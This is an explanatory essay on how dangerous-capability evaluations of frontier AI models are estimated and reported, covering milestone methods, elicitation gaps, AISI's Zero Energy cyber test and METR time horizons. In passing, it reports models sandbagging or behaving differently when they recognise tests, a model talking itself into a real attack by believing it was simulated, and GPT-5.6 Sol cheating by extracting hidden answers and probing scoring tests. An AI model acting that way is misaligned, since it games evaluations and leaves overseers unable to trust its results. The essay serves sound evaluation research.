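A model that completes a task once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail every attempt in a test of ordinary size. For such tasks, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two indirect methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

Their milestone method splits a task into stages and starts the model at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The evaluator multiplies the success rates:

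$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times \dots \times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1}).$$

If a model passes each of four milestones 20% of the time, multiplying the four rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.16% for the whole task. Forty runs, ten per milestone, would probably include several milestone successes. The evaluator would need about 625 complete attempts to expect one success on the whole task.

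*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on tasks where models succeeded often enough for the true rate to be measured directly, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The estimates were good when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. They were too low when any correct final answer counted, as it would for a real attacker, because the models had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Under this second rule, the true rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks. The tasks had been chosen to be highly sequential, which favoured the method, so the error could be larger on an open-ended task such as breaking into a company.

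Multiplying the stages' success rates also assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. Suppose a hidden factor makes both stages of a two-stage task succeed in 10% of attempts and both fail in the rest. Testing either stage from a fresh start would show a 10% success rate, so the product would be 1%, but the model would complete the whole task 10% of the time.

Even when every run at every milestone fails, the bound can depend heavily on whether a model keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a task from Phuong and colleagues' evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts at individual milestones a model could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.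 The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the start, but 10 if the model keeps its progress.

An intruder who loses access after a mistake is close to the first case. Someone developing an attack program offline, who can save each part that works, is close to the second, and in that case forty failures in testing provide very little reassurance. Both figures depend on the assumption that a model does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm.

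For tasks in which a model fails a milestone every time, Phuong and colleagues proposed "expert best-of-N". At each step the model generates several possible actions, and an expert goes through them from the most to the least probable until one looks useful. If the expert picks option $i_j$ at step $j$, the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone is

$$\prod_{j} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

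The formula includes a factor of ½ for each step even if the model's first choice is always right, so a model that could do a ten-step task perfectly would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were always too low. Both of Phuong and colleagues' methods are optimistic rather than cautious, and a developer should not use either as an upper bound without a correction.

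Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried extrapolation. They wanted to know whether a model that gave no dangerous answer to a few hundred requests might give one to some request among tens of thousands. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but each request has a probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, and that probability can be informative even when it is tiny. They converted each one to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, took the ten highest scores in the test set, and fitted a straight line,

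$$\log(1/n) = a\psi + b,$$

where $1/n$ is the fraction of requests that score above $\psi$. Extending the line gives the most dangerous request to expect among any larger number.

In tests on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all settings, some with as few as 100 test requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an improvement, but the method still underestimates too often to provide a cautious bound.

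It also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. A determined attacker would change tactics after each refusal, but Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. Because the line depends on ten points, an unlucky test set can tilt it badly. The method is easiest to apply to short answers, whose probability the evaluator can read directly from the model. The evaluator cannot do this for a 20-hour network attack, and would need millions of runs to measure a one-in-a-million probability.

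### Why "no significant difference" is not a cautious bound

The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from AI help shows how a few successes can mislead. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

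Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the sequence. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the upper end would mean about 17% of novices succeeding with AI.

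A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if AI made no difference. A non-significant result may mean that AI has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. A trial with two people in each group, for example, could not find a significant difference however large the effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of finishing.

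To get more from the data, the researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five of the trial's tasks after seeing the results. The model allowed for differences in people's skill and for AI helping more with some tasks than others. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the core sequence, it estimated a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

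The direct comparison and the model give opposite results because the model also uses data from tasks that many more people completed. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. These additional data make the model's estimate more informative than one based on nine completions, provided that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. But the researchers chose this analysis post hoc, after they knew the main result, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to beforehand.

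The cautious figure from this trial is 2.62, the upper end of both intervals. If a developer had decided in advance that tripling novices' success rate would be dangerous, the trial would be evidence against that level of danger. If the developer had chosen doubling instead, the trial would not settle the question. Reporting only "no significant difference" would not support either conclusion, because it doesn't show how large an effect the study could have missed.

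Even 2.62 applies only to the average novice using mid-2025 models as these participants did. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, particularly for newer models or for people with better tools.

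## Allowing for ability that the test missed

Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 different hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The exact 95% interval runs from 13% to 29%, which is below the hypothetical policy's 30% threshold, but it accounts only for chance. If the model was tested without a tool that any serious attacker would give it, its success rate with that tool might be 40%.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability a determined user could get out of the same model. It can be much larger than the sampling error.

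### Where the gap comes from

Tests often miss ability because the software around the model is weak. In 2025, Palisade Research ran two hacking contests in which outside teams entered AI agents against people. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, one team spent about 500 hours building its agent, and another spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing agents. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 tasks in the first contest, but the best agent in the second solved only 20 of 62. The second contest's tasks were harder, but many also required agents to work with external machines, and the teams had designed most of the agents to run locally. The score of 20 therefore partly measures the software around the model.

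Refusals can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get past a model's safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose both models refused at those rates on a set of hacking tasks, and that without refusals Astra could complete 60% of the tasks and Sol 30%. Astra would score about 5% and Sol about 12%, so the more capable model would look less dangerous. Those scores might fairly indicate what an ordinary account holder could do, but they would not show what someone with a stolen copy of the model could do.

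Tests with small budgets also miss ability. In its regular tests of narrow cyber skills, AISI caps the tokens and allows five attempts per task. A test before release also can't include tools that users will build afterwards. If the developer publishes the model's weights, people can keep improving those tools and retraining the model for years, and the developer can't withdraw it.

### METR's guidelines and what followed

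In March 2024, METR published an early procedure for dealing with these problems. It was meant to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model good tools and trains it to use them and to follow instructions, then improves the setup on practice tasks. The final score comes from separate test tasks, so that tailoring the setup to the practice tasks doesn't inflate it.

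The procedure depends on why each run failed. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, crashes and instructions that the software cut off by mistake. The evaluator can fix the fault and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or can count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to overcome such failures on the practice tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task could harm performance on others. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens. Evaluators can treat these failures as spurious, or work on them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

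These choices change the score. If 10 of the 80 failures in the example were crashes or refusals, counting them as successes would raise the rate from 20% to 30%. Leaving them out would give 20 successes in 90, or 22%. Running them again would give a rate between 20% and 30%. This is the best option because a run that crashed halfway might have failed anyway.

METR also wanted researchers to read every test run that fell short of the best score, explain why, and declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team could later check the declaration by trying to improve the result themselves. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

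Later practice has adopted parts of this. AISI ran its Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards off. Outside review has also begun. METR (2026) examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's changes, and recommended the original to readers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. These reviews cover a developer's whole argument, though, and readers still need to know what the testers tried and how much it helped.

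### How much effort is enough

The evaluator should put in at least as much effort as the attacker in the threat model could. If a criminal group could put 500 hours into building an agent, a failed test after 17 hours of work is weak evidence that the group would fail too. Readers can make that comparison if the evaluator reports the hours, the staff's expertise, the tools and the token budget.

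Testers should also have the same access to the model as the attacker would. An attacker who can use a model only through the developer's website can't retrain it, so a test on a retrained version may overstate that attacker's ability. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and a thief or an employee with access to a closed model could retrain it too. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists pre-release tests of deliberate retraining for harm among its priorities for open-weight models.

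Measuring the score at several levels of effort also helps. Suppose a model completes 10% of the tasks after one hour of work on the setup, 15% after ten hours and 20% after a hundred. The score is still rising by five points for every tenfold increase in effort, so an attacker with a thousand hours might reach 25%. If the score had stayed at 20% from ten hours to a hundred, the evaluator would have some reason to think that the easy gains were over, though a much better idea could still raise the score.

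### From a measured 20% to a reported range

Imagine that a second team had spent 200 hours improving the setup for an earlier, similar model, and that its success rate on comparable tasks rose from 25% to 40%. The odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures, went from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3, so the extra work doubled them. If the gain multiplies the odds by $g$, a measured rate $p$ becomes

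$$p' = \frac{gp}{1-p+gp}.$$

With $g = 2$, the new model's 20% becomes 33%. Applying the same gain to both ends of the interval gives 22% to 45%. If extra work had tripled the odds on another model, the evaluator could also show the result for $g = 3$.

| Assumption about elicitation | Estimate | Range from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|
| No gain beyond the test | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| Extra work doubles the odds | 33% | 22% to 45% |
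| Extra work triples the odds | 43% | 30% to 55% |

A report could then say: "The model completed 20% of the tasks as tested. We report a range of 13% to 45%, which allows for chance and for a gain like the one that 200 hours of work produced on an earlier model." This range no longer rules out the 30% threshold. The report should also say that the range isn't a 95% interval, because nobody knows how often a gain on one model carries over to the next.

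Multiplying the odds is a convenient assumption because the result can never exceed 100%. The choice of method hardly matters in this example, where adding the earlier gain of 15 percentage points would give 35% and multiplying the rate by 1.6 would give 32%. But for a measured rate of 2%, adding 15 points gives 17%, while doubling the odds gives just 4%. If every run fails, any multiplier leaves the estimate at zero, so the evaluator should apply it to the upper bound instead. After ten failures in ten runs, doubling the odds would raise the one-sided bound from 26% to 41%.

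The same calculation can set the size of a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the measured ability that triggers action and the ability thought to be dangerous. If a 30% success rate is dangerous and extra work might double the odds of success, the developer should act at a measured rate of about 18%. If extra work might triple the odds, the developer should act at 12.5%. The margin must also allow for sampling error. In a test of 100 tasks, the upper end of the exact interval stays below 18% only if the model completes ten tasks or fewer.

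A margin this large would trigger unnecessary safeguards for a model that can complete only 18% of the tasks, however much work anyone puts in. Evaluators should shrink the margin once they have built the better setup into the test, because otherwise they would count the same gain twice.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, evaluators cannot use the gain that better tools produced in an earlier model to estimate how much ability this one is hiding.

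According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected that it was being watched. Anthropic called the effect "moderate" and did not think it was hiding important problems. The finding concerns conduct and doesn't show that the model concealed a skill such as hacking.

Believing that it is in a test can also make a model do more harm. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressman, the model then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Such a belief could therefore raise a hacking score as well as lower it.

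Evaluators can report how often the model mentioned being tested and whether its results differed in those runs. Suppose it mentioned a test in 30 of the 100 runs and succeeded in three of those (10%), compared with 17 of the other 70 (24%). The difference is a warning sign, but it could be due to chance, or the harder tasks might look more artificial. The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one set of behavioural tests from transcripts in which the model didn't say it was being tested, but called this precaution "far from enough".

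METR's guidelines suggest trying the whole procedure on a model that has been trained to conceal its ability. If the model scores lower than it would without the concealment, the procedure has missed some of its ability. Passing this check is reassuring about that kind of concealment, but the procedure might still miss a model that learned to underperform in some other way. The Singapore Consensus makes it a research priority to develop tests that work even when the model can tell it is being tested.

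In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to work against Anthropic's checks without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that this argument is based on tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without a written trace and at disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on these tests on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about these capabilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

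Anthropic also argues that models' recognition of tests only partly undermines its assessments of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably, and more so if the model is dangerous. That is the hardest part of the disagreement to settle, because good results are least informative when a model is dangerous, which is what the tests are meant to detect.

Anthropic concluded that its arguments supported a "very low" rating for the main misalignment risks, but raised it to "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the February rating had been "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The allowance for everything the tests might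 have missed is one step on a verbal scale, and readers can't tell from the words alone whether that step doubles the risk or multiplies it by ten. It may not have changed the overall rating. Mowshowitz agrees with the increase but points out that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total would have been at least "low" anyway.

Tests can also miss ability because they are too easy. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. A model that scores close to 100% might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

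### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy test had errors in both directions. AISI spent five months building the simulated network. The goal was an administrator's password hash (a scrambled but reusable form of the password), and AISI planted no route to it. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

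GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, but an infrastructure problem interrupted a twelfth. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable and makes little difference here. The lower end of the exact 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 72% without that run, and would be 62% if it counted as a failure. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the lower end is 74%.

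AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reported. AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber ability all year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026), and progress still exceeded them. Forecasters who repeatedly revise in the same direction are probably underestimating their uncertainty.

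AISI also said that the models' true abilities probably exceed what its tests had shown, because the models had done original security research of a kind it hadn't seen in earlier tests. Help Net Security adds that AISI expected better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was already 100%, so any improvement would have to be faster or cheaper attacks, or success on a harder network.

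But the faulty router setting, which AISI's review had missed, made the test easier by giving the models early access to internal systems, though not to login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside. AISI plans to test both outside and inside starting positions in the next version.

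The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. But it does narrow AISI's "floor", which applies to an attack that starts inside a network like this one, with nobody defending it. The results don't establish a minimum success rate for breaking in from outside.

### Errors that overstate ability

If a model has seen a task's solution in training, completing the task is weak evidence of its skill. Suppose that ten of the 100 tasks in the earlier example had solutions on the public web, and that the model completed all ten. It completed only ten of the other 90, so removing the leaked tasks would lower the success rate from 20% to 11%. Doubling the odds to allow for ability that the test failed to elicit would then bring the estimate back to 20%. If a report gave only the final 20%, readers would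 not see that two large corrections had cancelled out.

METR's guidelines say that a high score alone isn't enough to show that a model memorised a task. Better evidence would be long passages that match a known solution, a correct answer after poor reasoning, or a finished program written without the repeated debugging that the task should have needed. Without a rule like this, a developer could dismiss any alarming success as memorisation.

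Faulty scoring needs similar care. METR proposed changing and rerunning a task that looked too easy only if the software had a clear bug or a new human trial showed that the task was easier than the original trial had suggested. Its rules are stricter about throwing out successes than about correcting failures, because a developer has more to gain from a low score. This strictness protects against manipulation but can leave false successes in the score, so evaluators should also report the score without the doubtful ones.

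Setup mistakes can make a test easier or harder. DataCentreNews UK reported that faults may have made some runs harder in another of AISI's cyber tests in 2026. Evaluators will tend to underestimate ability if they investigate only surprising successes, and to overestimate it if they investigate only surprising failures. It is better to inspect both, using rules written before they know the results.

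Missing defenders are harder to correct for. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI's simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and don't penalise models for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines, but no one responded to what it detected. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said attacks like these would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Without tests against real defenders, any percentage discount for their absence would be a guess. It is clearer to report the result as a success rate against an undefended network.

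### Reporting a gap that nobody can measure

The simplest option is to say that the model can complete "at least 20%" of the tasks with the evaluator's tools and budget. This describes the result fairly once the evaluator has checked for leaks and scoring errors, although the 20% is still subject to sampling error. It doesn't help a developer show that the model is below a 30% threshold, because "at least 20%" is compatible with any higher rate.

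A safety margin gives the developer a figure to act on. It suits cases where the test missed ability because of weak tools or small budgets, since evaluators can measure how much extra work helped on similar models. Without such measurements, the size of the margin is a judgement, and the report should say so.

The evaluators could also estimate a probability, such as "we think there is a 40% chance that a team with 500 hours could get this model above 30%". The number may look more precise than the evidence behind it, but another team can test the forecast by spending the 500 hours. Over many such forecasts, readers can learn how far to trust the forecasters. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was specific enough to be shown wrong.

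For deliberate underperformance, there may be no comparable cases from which to estimate a margin or a probability. It is then reasonable to give no number, provided the report describes how the testers looked for underperformance and what they couldn't check. That description should be in the same table as the 20%, because readers who see only the table will otherwise assume that the gap is zero.

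## How reporting choices changed METR's time-horizon figures

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR publishes its method, intervals and corrections, so outsiders can see how much each reporting choice changes the result. On the web page with its latest figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them. A four-hour horizon means that the task would take a person four hours, not that a model works alone for that long, and models usually finish much faster.

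### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR (2026) fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

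$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

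To get the interval, METR randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It fits the curve again to each sample drawn this way, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Most of the intervals discussed earlier covered only random variation between runs, but this one also covers variation due to which tasks METR happened to include.

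### 50% or 80%

In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, because the horizon at any success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The two published figures imply a slope of about 0.58, so the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives a 20% horizon of about 52 hours and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but neither is a measurement. METR's enlarged 2026 suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and one of the method's main authors estimates in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty.

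Critics say that succeeding half the time is a low bar. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with success rates on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adjusted the 16-minute figure for unclear requests and faulty tools.

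Part of that gap comes from how the tasks were timed. METR's testers start without background knowledge, and Naam says a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The METR-scale figures are also extrapolated from a general capability index, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR agrees in its note that a 50% horizon isn't enough to determine which work people can hand over to a model, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more.

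A 50% success threshold may be too high for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker who can easily retry might accept a 20% success rate. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore let it complete only about two-thirds of these tasks.

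### A different set of tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It also moved to different testing software. The models were the same ones as before, but their horizons changed:

| Model | Old suite, minutes (95% interval) | New suite, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
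| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

METR's central estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon rose by half an hour, while the upper end of the interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. Going by the central estimate, the model was slightly more capable than METR had thought, but a developer relying on the upper end could have ruled out time horizons above about 12 hours, rather than only those above 21.

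When METR changed its task suite, its estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. A chart that used the old suite for early models and the new suite for recent ones would reflect the change in tasks as well as the models' progress.

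In a related criticism of the original suite, *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which mattered most for models released in 2025. The fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although the model solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long.

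METR largely accepts the point about task selection. In its March analysis, METR ranks the choice of tasks as the biggest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about the curve, and often worth a factor of two in each direction. The interval reflects only part of this uncertainty, because METR can resample only the tasks it already has and so cannot account for kinds of work missing from the whole suite.

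### A different curve

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in its fitting procedure and cut the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. The procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

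Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's 50% horizon. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The real curve had to be shallow to account for a few surprising failures on short tasks, and this raised the success rate it predicted on long ones.

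METR tried several other changes to the analysis:

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published, February 2026 | About 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Corrected, with an adjustment for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
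| Corrected, private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

All but the last of these are inside the original interval of 6 to 98 hours, so readers who took that interval seriously had little reason to be surprised by the correction, though anyone who had quoted "14.5 hours" would have had to retract it.

The private-only figure leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a handful of AI research tasks in a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100% on four of them, where Opus 4.5 had scored 50% or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If they are, leaving these tasks out would be a poor choice for a safety judgement, because speeding up AI research is one of the dangers METR is trying to assess.

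### Unreliable human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task its author wrote, METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of individual measured times are within a factor of three. Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of the most capable models, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately the ones whose times METR overestimated, and models that solve them get too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added further random errors to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested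 that correcting the errors would lower these models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. But if someone works for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This could roughly offset METR's 30% reduction, although nobody has combined both corrections in one model.

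The time-horizon figures also depend on which people METR timed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR used a small, biased sample of its peers and set contrived tasks. METR says its testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, and accepts that top engineers would be faster. Faster testers would shorten the human times and so lower every model's horizon. METR also acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones.

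Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, they would be an imperfect guide to how difficult tasks are for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. METR also calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty.

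### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used trial submissions to find out what the hidden scoring tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
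|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is an optimistic choice for a safety judgement, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting range had an upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. That is 285 times the upper end under the standard rule, while the central estimates differ by a factor of about six.

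The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run those tasks again, but evaluators may not have time to do this before a release. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That is a reasonable way to judge what is likely, but it would not be a reliable way to detect a model that really had jumped ahead of the trend.

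### The ceiling of the suite

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, its original estimates depended mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the suite, but it soon had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

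Sixteen hours was the point beyond which METR no longer trusted its central estimate. The lower bound was 8.5 hours, so the words "at least" could mislead readers.

The upper end of such an interval is the least certain part because it depends on a few failures at long tasks. Suppose a model's only failures at long tasks came from three of the suite's 80 or so families. About 5% of METR's random draws would include none of the three. In those draws, the model would succeed at every long task, so there would be little data to bring the fitted curve down to 50%. The upper end of a 95% interval depends on the highest 2.5% of draws, so it could be almost any large number. The lower end is much steadier because it depends on many shorter tasks.

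Opus 4.6's original interval extended much further above the central estimate than below it. The upper end was nearly seven times the estimate, while the lower end was about two-fifths of it. Yet a developer needs the upper end to rule out a danger. If a developer regarded a 40-hour horizon as dangerous, an upper end of 98 hours would mean that the test had not ruled out a horizon that long.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.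 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. If METR has to estimate most of the task lengths, it will replace one source of uncertainty at the upper end with another. The judgement tasks address a different weakness, since a model could have a very long horizon on work that a computer can score and still be poor at choosing what to research.

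### A figure for a trend and a figure for safety

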